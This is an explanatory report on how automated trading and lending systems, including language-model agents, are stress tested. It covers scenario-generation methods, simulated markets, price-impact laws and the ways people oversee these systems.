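# Stress Testing AI Trading and Decision Systems, and Keeping Humans in the Loop

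## What automated trading and lending systems do, and what a stress test is

Automated trading systems are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell in financial markets, or carry out such decisions, with little or no human action on each order. Automated lending systems score loan applicants, set interest rates, and approve or refuse credit. Banks, investment funds and a growing number of private investors use these systems. A stress test puts such a system through severe but possible conditions, such as a market crash or a deep recession, and records its losses, decisions and failures.

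People run these tests because a system can lose the most in severe conditions, which are rare, so it has the least data about them. Ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500 trading days, and only a handful of those resemble a crash. Statisticians call this rare, extreme end of a distribution the tail.

### From information to a changed price

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is an industry body for banks, funds and other firms in wholesale markets. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) includes an illustrative case of a currency dealer, a firm that continuously quotes one price at which it will buy and another at which it will sell. The dealer has added AI to its trading system at several points. The steps below come from FMSB until the order leaves the firm, and the figures are made up for illustration.

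Suppose the European Central Bank hints at lower interest rates. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) reads the statement and the news coverage and produces a signal, roughly a score for how sentiment has shifted. Other models combine that signal with market data. One predicts where the euro will trade over the next few minutes, another compares a currency dealer's holdings with the risk it is willing to carry, and another estimates how much a sale would cost. Suppose the dealer holds more euros than it wants and the first of these models predicts that the euro will fall. An execution algorithm, which determines how, where and when to trade, then decides to sell 8 million euros now.

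Before the order leaves the firm, ordinary code checks it against limits on position, order size and price. This code is separate from the AI, so a wild prediction can still lead to a bad order, but not one that exceeds these limits.

The order then reaches an exchange or another electronic venue, where buyers' orders wait in a queue sorted by price. Say one buyer wants 5 million euros at $1.1000 and the next wants 5 million at $1.0999. The 8 million euro sale uses up all of the first bid and 3 million of the second, so the best price a seller can now get is $1.0999. This drop of a hundredth of a cent is the order's price impact.

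The size of the impact depends on liquidity, meaning how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. If the second buyer had been waiting at $1.0950, the same sale would have moved the price fifty times as far. Either way, every other system in the market takes the new price as input and may place orders in response.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes lenders using AI to pre-screen applicants, score applications, price loans and make provisions, which are sums a bank sets aside against expected losses. Some lenders use it at several of these stages, though the Bank judged in April 2025 that AI in credit risk management as a whole was still at an early stage. Approving one loan does not move a market price within milliseconds, as an automated trade can, so a person has time to read the file before the bank releases any money. But the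 lender may not learn for months or years that an approval was a mistake, and the system could repeat that mistake thousands of times before the first borrowers default.

### Four kinds of system

The word "AI" covers programs that behave very differently under stress. They also differ in decision latency, the time between new information arriving and the system placing an order in response. The latencies below are rough orders of magnitude because hardware and design vary a lot.

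A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote out in full, such as "sell if the price falls 5% below its peak." Another common type splits a large order across the day in proportion to expected trading volume, to keep its average price close to the market's. The fastest fixed-rule systems respond in microseconds (millionths of a second). A tester can read the rule and work out what it will do in any situation, but can learn little from it about what happens when a thousand other firms run a similar rule.

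Training adjusts a prediction model until its outputs match known outcomes in past data. The finished model produces a number, such as the likely price ten seconds from now or the probability that a borrower defaults. One popular type, the gradient-boosted tree model, adds together many small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Lenders use these models to score applicants. In trading, the Bank of England found firms using decision trees to improve the forecasts that feed their rule-based algorithms. A small model produces its number in microseconds to milliseconds, and a separate rule usually turns that number into an action.

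A reinforcement-learning trader learns from scores that its designers assign to the results of its actions, for instance based on how cheaply it completed a large sale. It usually starts in a simulated market and gradually shifts towards actions that scored well. In FMSB's currency case, this technique helps to execute orders and adjust the prices that clients see. Once trained, such a system can be about as fast as a prediction model. Some versions keep learning from live trading, which makes testing difficult because the system changes slightly after it has passed a test.

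A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads information, makes decisions, and can place orders through tools. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) distinguishes these agents from conventional algorithmic trading by their adaptability and their grasp of context in ordinary language. Many published designs split the work among several copies of a model with different roles, such as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. The reading and writing typically take seconds to minutes per decision. This delay is why FMSB's currency dealer keeps its language model several steps away from clients and venues.

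FMSB argues that the risk of an AI comes from the scope and complexity of its task, not from the technique it uses. An advanced model that only forecasts trading volume can do less harm than a one-line rule with authority to sell everything. But technique matters a great deal for testing, because nobody can read a large neural network the way they can read a rule. Testers have to run it to learn how it behaves. FMSB accepts this when it recommends monitoring models' outputs over trying to explain their inner workings.

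### Why a system can pass a backtest and fail a stress test

The usual way to evaluate a trading system is a backtest, which runs the system on past market data. The system's own orders do not change the recorded prices. One common measure is drawdown, the fall from a peak (or another stated reference value) to the lowest later point.

Suppose a fund owns 100,000 shares worth $100 each, or $10 million in all. Its system has a single rule, which is to sell everything if the price falls 5% from its peak. The fund will tolerate a drawdown of at most 10%.

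In the historical data, the price once fell to $95. The backtest assumes that the system sold all 100,000 shares at that recorded price, for $9.5 million. The drawdown is 5%, and the system passes.

Now run a stress scenario, a specified path of conditions that the system must live through. The price again falls to $95, but this time most buyers have withdrawn, and every 10,000 shares sold push the price down by $2. The system sells in ten lots. The first goes at $95, the second at $93, and so on down to $77 for the tenth. The average price is

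95 − 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) / 10 = 95 − 9 = $86.

The fund collects $8.6 million. Its drawdown is 14%, and the system fails. The rule and the initial fall in price are the same as in the backtest.

Real backtests often subtract an estimated trading cost, which works well in a calm market. If each lot moved the price by only 10 cents, the average would be $94.55 and the drawdown 5.45%, close to the simple backtest. But on the day in this example, an estimate based on calm days is too low by a factor of twenty. Subtracting a cost also leaves the recorded prices unchanged. In the stress scenario the price ends at $75, which gives any other fund with a similar rule a reason to sell too. The historical record can't show that second round of selling, because the fund's sale never took place in it. Something similar happened on a far larger scale in the Flash Crash of 2010, which Wang and Saxena describe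 as briefly erasing nearly a trillion dollars.

For a lending model, the scenario is more likely to be a jump in unemployment and a fall in house prices. The tester then checks how many approved borrowers default, whether the lender's provisions cover the losses, and whether the model keeps approving the same kinds of applicant as conditions worsen.

### Where a person can stand

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. Examples include a loan officer who signs off on each application and an investor who confirms each trade on a phone.

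A person can also watch the system act and step in when something looks wrong. This arrangement is called a human on the loop, and it is how traders usually supervise algorithms. The supervisor may have a kill switch, which stops the system from trading and cancels its open orders.

The person can also act beforehand by choosing pre-set limits, which are caps on position, order size or loss that simple code outside the model enforces. These limits hold even if the person is asleep when a crisis comes.

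A system's speed limits how people can oversee it. If an approver needs 30 seconds per order, a system that decides in 100 microseconds could have made 300,000 decisions in the meantime. People therefore can't approve each order in fast trading, and most of the human judgement has to go into setting the limits. Language-model agents are slow enough for prior approval, at least when one investor uses one agent. It is much less clear that approval works for a firm running thousands of them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

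### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

Adoption figures tend to combine firms that use AI for any purpose with firms whose AI has authority to place orders. FMSB's February 2026 review helps separate the two by sorting uses of AI in trading into support tools, such as summarising research or turning a client's chat message into a trade ticket; inputs, such as a price forecast that feeds a conventional algorithm; and system logic, where AI makes part of the trading decision itself, for example by choosing the venue for an order. Inputs were the most commonly cited use. FMSB found no fully autonomous trading systems in wholesale markets and no known use of generative AI, the family that includes language models, in direct trading applications.

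The review draws on discussions with FMSB's members, so it is the industry's own account of its practices. Breeden told a conference in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. She based her description of current practice on the FMSB review, so it is not independent evidence.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, also survey AI use in financial services. Adoption rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). The fourth edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reported that adoption had reached 86%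 but that use in autonomous trading and execution remained limited.

The figures on authority look very different. A Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times story, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), gives these results from the same survey:

| Survey result, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Firms that give agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
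| Firms that expect agents to execute trades within a year | under 10% |
| Firms' most important AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 53% |
| Firms that report a deep understanding of those outside systems | 24% |

About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms, and all the answers were self-reported. The 80% figure is also somewhat doubtful. Alexander and Xiao (2026) pointed out in *An agentic bank?* that the industry makes claims about AI adoption without clearly defining it, and what one bank calls an "agent" another may call a search tool. The question about executing trades is harder to misread. 凤凰网 also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

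Professional traders do not expect AI agents to replace them soon. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, published in November by the trade publication Risk.net, St. Clair (2026) reported that practitioners cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They know the work well, but their forecast may be biased because it concerns their own jobs.

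Private investors have moved faster. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated trading accounts. These agents can trade a set amount of money without a human approving each transaction, as The Information reported, and customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. By late September Robinhood (2026) counted over 150,000, though some may be inactive. That is about half a percent of the roughly 29 million customers cited in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

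Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as "transacting", but a tool use can be as small as looking up a price. The figure works out to around 200 uses per account per day, and most of those are probably not trades.

In September Robinhood announced agents built into its app, which need no technical setup. A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English. The agent can access only the money in its own account, and the customer can set limits on its trading. Robinhood says the customer must approve each trade by default but can switch this requirement off at any time. A private investor can therefore already give a language model a kind of authority that Goldman Sachs withholds from AI on its own trading desks. eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

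## How extreme scenarios are constructed

The $10 million fund in the earlier example failed in an invented scenario. A real test needs a scenario severe enough to strain the system and plausible enough for the system's owner to act on the result. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) points out that handpicked scenarios can miss dangerous combinations of shocks or focus on combinations too unlikely to matter. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the severity comes from past data and how much from assumptions.

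### Replaying past crises

The simplest method takes recorded prices from a past crisis, converts them to percentage changes, and applies those changes to today's positions. This produces a single path, which nobody can call impossible because the changes really happened. It also keeps details that few people would think to invent, such as which assets fell together and how long each pause in the selling lasted.

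The result of a stress test that replays a past crisis depends heavily on which crisis is chosen. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) includes past values of a broad US share index, which fell 46% between March 2000 and September 2002. In the first quarter of 2020 it fell 21%, then regained most of the loss within three months. A system that buys after every fall would lose money for over two years in a replay of the first crisis but appear very successful in a replay of the second.

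There are few past crises to replay, and if a system was trained on data from 2020, that year's crisis is already in its training data. As in any backtest, the recorded prices also don't reflect the effects of the system's own orders.

### Writing a scenario by hand

Experts can instead devise a crisis that has not happened. The best-known example comes from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which tests each year whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. Its final "severely adverse" scenario for 2026 gives quarterly values for 28 economic and financial variables up to early 2029. In the scenario, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. Unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall 30% and commercial property prices fall 39%.

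The table shows the paths for shares and for the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US shares.

| Quarter | Share index at end of quarter | Change since end of 2025 | Highest daily VIX close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (actual) | 67,502 | | 26.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 41,364 | −39% | 59.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 34,732 | −49% | 72.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 28,490 | −58% | 70.9 |
| Q1 2029 | 55,200 | −18% | 28.2 |

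The Fed used both rules and judgement to set these numbers. Published guides give it a range for many of the variables, and it mostly chose values near the top third. Its guide for shares calls for a bigger fall after a bigger rise, and the index had gained 16% during 2025. In the previous year's scenario, shares fell 50%, according to a comparison the Federal Reserve (2026) published with the June results. A small economic model then calculates GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates from the unemployment path, so that the variables are consistent with each other.

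The VIX peaks at 72 in the scenario, below the 82.7 it reached in the first quarter of 2020. But it stays above 50 for seven quarters in the scenario, whereas in 2020 it dropped below 50 within two.

Banks with large trading operations face an additional global market shock, which revalues the positions they held on October 17, 2025. In this shock, investors expect persistently high inflation and government bond yields rise, whereas in the main scenario, a recession, the ten-year yield falls from 4.1% to 2.3%. A bank that protects itself with government bonds would therefore gain from them in the recession and lose on them in the market shock. Using both scenarios is a sensible way to detect a hedge that works in only one kind of crisis.

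Quarterly values are too coarse for testing a trading system. The rule from the earlier example sells everything once the price is 5% below its peak. If the 39% fall in the first quarter is spread evenly over 60 trading days, the price drops about 0.8% a day and the rule sells on the seventh day, after losing about 5.5%. If most of the fall happens overnight after bad news, the rule has no chance to sell near its trigger and takes nearly the whole loss. Both paths match the quarterly values in the table. The tester therefore has to add daily or even millisecond price movements and specify how many buyers remain, and these choices can decide whether the system passes.

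A broader criticism is that a handful of hand-built paths understates tail risk because it leaves out the rest of the distribution. *A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) traces this criticism to earlier work by Schuermann.

### Reshuffling history

A block bootstrap produces thousands of paths from one real history. The program picks a random day, copies the returns of all assets for a run of consecutive days, then repeats from another random day until the new path is long enough.

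*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses this method to supply the underlying price moves for a simulated market. It draws blocks of random length, averaging 20 days, from 8,312 days of returns on 20 large US stocks between 1990 and 2022. Each block copies every stock from the same days, which preserves the tendency of stocks to fall together in a crisis. Copying runs of days also preserves volatility clustering, the tendency of days with large price moves to follow one another, which drawing single days at random would destroy.

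No single day in the new paths can be worse than the worst day in the record. However, a whole month can be worse than any recorded month, because the program may place a block from October 2008 right next to one from March 2020. Cutting the record into blocks affects slow declines most. Block lengths are random and average 20 days, so only about one block in twenty lasts longer than 60 days, and a decline as long as that of 2000 to 2002 hardly ever survives intact. Kohli's 20 stocks have prices for the whole 33 years, so none of these companies went bankrupt in that time.

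### Extrapolating beyond the worst recorded day

Risk managers often summarise the tail with two numbers. The 5% value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in the worst 5% of cases, and expected shortfall is the average loss within that 5%. For rarer events, there may be too little data to estimate these numbers directly, which *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) describes as a common problem.

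Extreme value theory fills the gap by assuming a shape for the tail. In its peaks-over-threshold method, the tester picks a high threshold u, keeps only the losses above it, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. A mathematical theorem justifies this curve for a wide range of distributions if the threshold is high enough. The probability that a day's loss X exceeds some larger value x is then roughly

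P(X > x) ≈ (Nᵤ / n) × [1 + ξ(x − u) / β]^(−1/ξ)

where n is the number of days in the data and Nᵤ is the number of days with losses above u. The scale β describes how large the excesses typically are. The shape ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out, and a larger ξ makes enormous losses more likely.

Suppose 100 of 2,500 days have losses above 2%, and the fit gives β = 0.8% and ξ = 0.3. The estimated chance of a 15% loss in one day is

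0.04 × [1 + 0.3 × 13 / 0.8]^(−3.33) ≈ 0.00011,

or about once in 36 years. That is a useful thing to learn from ten years of data that may contain no such day.

The estimate is also fragile. With ξ = 0.1 and the same β, it becomes once in about 1,500 years. With a hundred large losses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.13, so the data can't reliably distinguish these two values. Lowering the threshold adds data, but it also lets in ordinary days that provide little information about crashes. The basic formula also ignores clustering, and it gives the size and frequency of a loss but not which assets fall or in what order.

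### Searching for the worst plausible move

A tester who wants to know which assets fall can define a region of plausible market moves and search it for the move that causes the largest loss. Deo cites a 2009 paper by Breuer and colleagues as an example of this approach.

Let r be the list of the assets' returns over one day, μ their average returns, and w the portfolio's weights. The covariance matrix Σ records each asset's volatility and how the assets move together. Call a move plausible if

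(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ) ≤ k².

This region is an ellipse for two assets and an ellipsoid for more. It stretches furthest in the directions the assets usually move, so a joint fall in two highly correlated stocks counts as more plausible than an equally large move in opposite directions. k sets the size of the region, roughly in standard deviations.

The worst move minimises the portfolio's return wᵀr within this region. To find it, write r = μ + Σ^(1/2) z, where z is a list of uncorrelated shocks. The condition on r becomes a simple limit on the length of z, namely |z| ≤ k, and the portfolio's return becomes

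wᵀr = wᵀμ + (Σ^(1/2) w)ᵀ z.

The last term is lowest when z points in exactly the opposite direction to Σ^(1/2) w and has the full length k. Its length is k and the length of Σ^(1/2) w is √(wᵀΣw), so

z* = −k Σ^(1/2) w / √(wᵀΣw).

Substituting this back into r = μ + Σ^(1/2) z gives the worst move and the worst return:

r* = μ − k Σw / √(wᵀΣw),  wᵀr* = wᵀμ − k √(wᵀΣw).

Now take a portfolio split equally between two assets with average returns of zero, daily volatilities of 1% and 2%, and a correlation of 0.3. Working in percentage points, the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is 0.3 × 1 × 2 = 0.6. Then

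Σw = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 4) = (0.8, 2.3),

√(wᵀΣw) = √(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.3) = √1.55 ≈ 1.245.

With k = 5, the assets fall by 5 × 0.8 / 1.245 ≈ 3.2% and 5 × 2.3 / 1.245 ≈ 9.2%, and the portfolio loses 6.2%. If the correlation is 0.9, the loss rises to about 7.3%. Correlations tend to rise in a crisis, so a covariance matrix estimated from calm days understates the worst-case loss.

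The plausibility of k = 5 depends on the assumed distribution of returns. If returns follow a normal distribution, a day outside this region occurs about once in 1,000 years. With the same volatilities and correlation but a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common choice for fat-tailed returns, such a day occurs about once every nine months. The search finds the exact worst point in the region, but the formula doesn't determine how large the region should be.

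The formula also assumes that the portfolio's positions stay fixed, which is false if the system trades during the fall. And it assumes that the portfolio's value moves in proportion to the assets' prices, which is false if the portfolio holds options. In either case, the tester needs a computer search that runs the system on one candidate path after another.

### Starting from a ruinous loss

Reverse stress testing starts with a chosen loss and searches for its most likely cause. This may be a target loss, a maximum drawdown or the point of insolvency, as *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) explains. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) uses a common definition of the most likely cause: the combination of market moves with the highest probability density among all those that cause at least the chosen loss.

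For the two-asset portfolio this takes one line. If returns have a normal or t distribution with zero mean, the most likely way to lose an amount ℓ is

r = −ℓ Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Suppose a loss of 10% in a day would force the fund to close. With a correlation of 0.3, the most likely cause is a fall of 10 × 0.8 / 1.55 ≈ 5.2% in the less volatile asset and 14.8% in the other. These falls are in the same proportion as in the worst case for k = 5, but they are larger, with k ≈ 8. The fund's managers can then discuss whether such a day is plausible, which is easier than discussing an abstract probability.

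Real portfolios rarely allow such a simple formula. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a more general procedure: simulate many scenarios, keep those that cross the failure threshold, and look for the conditions most strongly associated with failure. Testers can apply the same procedure to a trading system by including the system's own decisions in each run. They can only find paths to failure that the simulator is able to produce. Reporting only the most likely cause can also hide another that is nearly as likely.

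### Generative models

A generative model is a neural network that learns from past market data to produce artificial data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into price paths and a second learns to distinguish those paths from real ones. The two train against each other until the artificial paths are hard to distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model learns by adding noise to real data in small steps and training a network to undo each step. To create a new path, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The survey *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026) covers applications from price series to order books, the queues of waiting orders at an exchange, but describes the field as relatively new.

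Models of order flow work at a finer scale. They are trained on records of individual orders, cancellations and trades, and generate each new event from recent events and the current state of the queue. The output is a stream of market activity in which spreads widen and buyers withdraw, detail that a quarterly scenario lacks. This detail is easy to get wrong in a crash, because small errors in each event can build up over thousands of events, and the training data may include few nearly empty queues.

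Generative models tend to reproduce tails poorly because they are usually trained to make artificial data resemble real data overall. Crash days are such a small part of the data that a model can get them badly wrong and still meet that goal. *Tail-GAN* addresses this by training a generator to reproduce the tail risk of chosen trading strategies.

Asadi and Li (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)*, build on that idea. Their generator takes the last five days of returns on nine US stocks and produces possible paths for the next ten days. The data run from 1984 to 2025, with 80% used for training and the rest split between validation and testing. Asadi and Li run two simple types of strategy on the generated paths, trend-following and betting on reversals, and compute the 5% VaR of each. Losses on real data should then exceed the VaR about 5% of the time.

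This happened 6.6% of the time for their best generator, which therefore slightly underestimated the risk. DCC-GARCH, a standard statistical model with changing volatilities and correlations, did far worse at 14.8%. A generator that ignored recent returns had a rate of 1.2%, so it greatly overestimated the risk.

Asadi and Li also trained versions of their generators against an opponent that searched for strategies whose risk the generator misestimated. This made little difference on the two ordinary types of strategy, but helped a lot on the worst strategies the opponent could find, especially for the simpler generators. That matters for stress testing because the system under test may trade in ways the generator's designers never considered. But the results concern the worst 5% of ten-day periods, so they don't establish that the generators are accurate in a crash that happens once in a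 generation.

### Can a model that has seen few crashes create new ones?

Like the trading systems they are supposed to test, generative models have few crashes to learn from. *Learning to Simulate from Heavy-Tailed Distribution via Diffusion Model* supports this concern by showing mathematically that existing diffusion models have trouble with tails both when they train and when they generate data.

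Older statistical generators can fail just as badly. Deo simulated a reinsurance network of 30 firms and tested a Gaussian copula, a common method that links several risks through their correlations. Although he gave it the correct distribution for each risk, it made joint extremes far too rare. In 100,000 draws, it produced no losses beyond the one-in-1,000 level, when it should have produced about 100.

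One response is to impose the shape of the tail instead of relying on the model to learn it. Deo's own method stretches real observations into more extreme ones by multiplying the largest shock in each observation by a chosen factor and the smaller shocks by less. For example, with a factor of 2, shocks of 10 and 3 become 20 and about 4.5. In the same simulated network, around one in 1,000 original observations would cross the threshold. Deo chose the factor so that about 50 stretched observations crossed it, and their losses closely matched the true distribution.

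*Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) combines this kind of constraint with a diffusion model. The method splits each extreme observation into its overall size and its direction, meaning the mix of risks behind it. The diffusion model learns directions from the 100 largest of 1,000 observations. The sizes come from a power law, the type of tail that extreme value theory gives when ξ is positive.

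They tested the method 1,000 times on a simulated network of 20 insurers exposed to 10 risks. The target was an event with a probability of 0.5% in which every insurer suffers a large loss at once, so a typical training sample contained about five examples. In each test, they estimated the loss each insurer would exceed in the worst tenth of such events and recorded the largest error among the 20. The median of this error across the tests was about 15%, compared with 25% when they used only the few real examples and 47% when they used a t-copula, a fatter-tailed relative of the Gaussian copula.

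Gupta and Deo also ran a reverse stress test on a smaller network of five insurers. For an event with a 2% probability, their method's average squared error in estimating the most likely cause was 0.059, compared with 0.193 for the t-copula. For a 1% event, the errors were closer, at 0.066 and 0.095.

These are good results, but the simulated data had a power-law tail, which is what the method assumes. Real markets have no known answer to check against. The constraint lets a model produce crashes larger than any in its training data, but the extra size comes from the power-law assumption.

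Another method is conditioning, in which the model learns how returns vary with some measure of stress and the tester then asks for a higher level of stress than any in the training data. *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (2025) tests this on the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID crash, using models trained on calmer periods with a lower VIX. The usual model starts from normally distributed noise. Replacing it with noise from the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution made the tail more accurate in the crisis periods, though normal noise was generally better for ordinary returns. So even with conditioning, the designer's choice of noise affects how severe the generated crashes are.

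*Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) uses a "crash intensity" setting to create artificial crashes for training a trading agent, and reports better results in the 2025 tariff crisis. But the paper lists 2025 among the periods whose patterns it used, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a crash it had never seen.

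Experts can also set the extreme values themselves. A tester could fix the 39% fall in share prices and the VIX of about 60 from the Fed's scenario, then have a generative model fill in the daily moves and the other assets to match. The model can still make these details too severe or too mild. In *Diffusion Generative Models Meet Compressed Sensing, with Applications to Imaging and Finance* (2025), a diffusion model trained on US economic data for stress testing matched the average and volatility of portfolio returns, but generated a heavier tail of losses than the real one.

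The objection is therefore mostly right about the mechanism of a crash, though mostly wrong about its size. Stretching and conditioning can produce a more severe version of a familiar kind of crisis, but not a market in which thousands of traders have begun to rely on the same language model. A person can at least write that scenario down, even if nobody can say how likely it is. The Fed allows for market shocks with no historical precedent, noting that the moves in US municipal bond markets in March and April 2020 would have looked unprecedented in any earlier scenario.

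## Simulated markets in which prices respond to the system under test

All of these methods produce price paths that stay the same whatever the tested system does. That is harmless when a private investor sells 50 Apple shares, but misleading when the seller is as large as the $10 million fund. It is also misleading when thousands of customers run the same system at once, because each order may be tiny but together they add up to a large one.

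Historical data can't show what would have happened without a given order. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) gives the example of an order for a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. on a particular day. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to compare that day with the same day without the order. In an agent-based simulation, prices arise from the orders of many simulated traders, so a tester can make this comparison by running the same day twice, with and without the system under test.

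### How a simulated market works

The designer first chooses how orders turn into prices. The detailed option is a limit order book, a queue like the one in the euro example. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept and waits in the queue if nobody takes it, while a market order takes the best price available, as *Similarity metrics for Different Market Scenarios in Abides* (2021) explains. If several waiting orders offer the same price, the simulated exchange in ABIDES fills the oldest first.

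The cheaper option is a price rule, which replaces the queue with one line of arithmetic. Wang and Saxena use one in the market they built for an experiment with 400 language-model agents. Every second,

change in price = λ × (shares in buy orders − shares in sell orders) + a little random noise.

λ starts at $0.0004 per share. If sell orders exceed buy orders by 1,000 shares, the price falls by 40 cents.

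The designer then fills the market with traders. The simplest kind, the zero-intelligence trader, places random orders around some estimate of the share's value. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) uses 100 traders of four kinds: some trade at random, some follow the trend, some buy after deep falls, and market makers keep offering both to buy and to sell. Wang and Saxena's value traders compare the share's price with its fundamental value (what it is really worth). They buy or sell 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference.

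News reaches these traders as changes in the fundamental value. In ABIDES, this value can follow real historical prices or a random path that tends to return to its average. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes a version with occasional "megashocks", sudden jumps that make the path look more like a real day's price chart.

ABIDES determines who trades first with a clock that counts nanoseconds, and it gives each trader a network delay and a computing delay. If a language model takes five seconds to decide, its order arrives after faster traders have moved the price.

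The tester then adds a shock. Wang and Saxena use a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733.3 shares per second, modelled on the Flash Crash of 2010. The price falls until the value traders are buying at the same rate, which takes a gap of 733.3 / 80 ≈ $9.17. Wang and Saxena report a fall of 9.2%, which matches this calculation if the share price starts at about $100.

To measure the effect of a shock, testers record every order and price, then compare the run with an otherwise identical one that lacks the shock. Simulated traders rely on random numbers, and if they all drew from one sequence, a single extra order could change every later draw. The two runs would then differ partly by chance. ABIDES avoids this by giving each trader a separate sequence.

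Byrd and colleagues used this method to study large purchases in a simulation of September 30, 2008, with 100 background traders. At 10 a.m. an extra trader placed one buy order, whose size varied between runs from 30% to 190% of the shares on offer near the best price. Larger orders raised the price more, and the effect lasted well beyond the order.

### The main open simulators

ABIDES is free to use and can simulate tens of thousands of traders. Its messages follow Nasdaq's published formats. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) describes how ABIDES can also replay a real order book, which lets researchers add traders that learn to a recorded day.

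Later projects mostly make it easier or faster to train such traders. ABIDES-Gym (2021) gives ABIDES the standard interface that reinforcement-learning programs use. ABIDES-MARL (2025) extends it to several learning traders at once, in markets where liquidity depends on what they do. JAX-LOB (2023) runs order books on graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, and *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) uses these chips to train many high-frequency traders together. *KineticSim* (2026) also runs fast on graphics processors, but it does not yet match orders continuously, as real stock exchanges do.

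Speed matters for stress testing because one run shows only one possible crash. The Bitcoin study above ran its market 500 times.

### How far an order moves the price

The simplest price-impact law is linear: an order that is twice as large moves the price twice as far. Wang and Saxena's rule is linear for any given λ. Real markets behave differently when a trader splits a large order into many small ones, which is how institutions usually trade. The average move is then close to

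move = Yσ√(Q/V),

where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q the size of the whole order, V the daily trading volume and Y a constant near one. This is the square-root law.

With Y = 1 and σ = 2%, the square-root law predicts that an order for 4% of daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.04 = 0.4%, and an order for 25% moves it by 2% × √0.25 = 1%. A linear rule that also predicts 0.4% for the smaller order predicts 2.5% for the larger one, so the choice of law matters most for the largest orders.

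The best evidence comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which uses data on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. It estimates the exponent on Q/V separately for 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one of two periods. The estimates averaged 0.489 and varied about as much as chance alone would produce if the true value were always 0.5. Y averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.5 across traders.

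Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root also fitted the market impact of trades in Apple shares much better than a straight line. This evidence is weaker because it covers one stock and the comparison rests on averages for four size groups. Vasaikar had no account data, so he had to guess which trades belonged together. His estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for wrong guesses. With values of Y from 0.34 to 1.5, the 0.4% in the example could be between about 0.14% and 0.6%.

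Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) argues for a mechanical cause, based on Tokyo data in which the impact of each small order also grows with the square root of its size and then fades. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026), Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth also favour a mechanical explanation and criticise a rival theory for requiring the market to work out which anonymous trades come from the same trader. They also note that researchers typically observe the law for orders up to about 10% of daily volume, so the 25% example extrapolates beyond the usual evidence.

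The law gives an estimate of the effect of many copies of one system. Suppose each copy sells 0.01% of daily volume. One copy alone moves the price by 0.02%, which a backtest can safely ignore. If 1,000 copies sell together, they sell 10% of daily volume and move the price by about 0.63%. This estimate assumes the copies act as one large trader, which seems reasonable if they sell the same share for the same reason at the same time.

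### Liquidity that thins as volatility rises

The square-root law describes average conditions, so it can greatly underestimate how far a sale lowers the price in a crash. Suppose the fund's 100,000 shares are 4% of daily volume. The law predicts that selling them lowers a $95 price by 0.4%, or 38 cents. In the stress scenario, the same sale lowered the price by $20 because most buyers had withdrawn.

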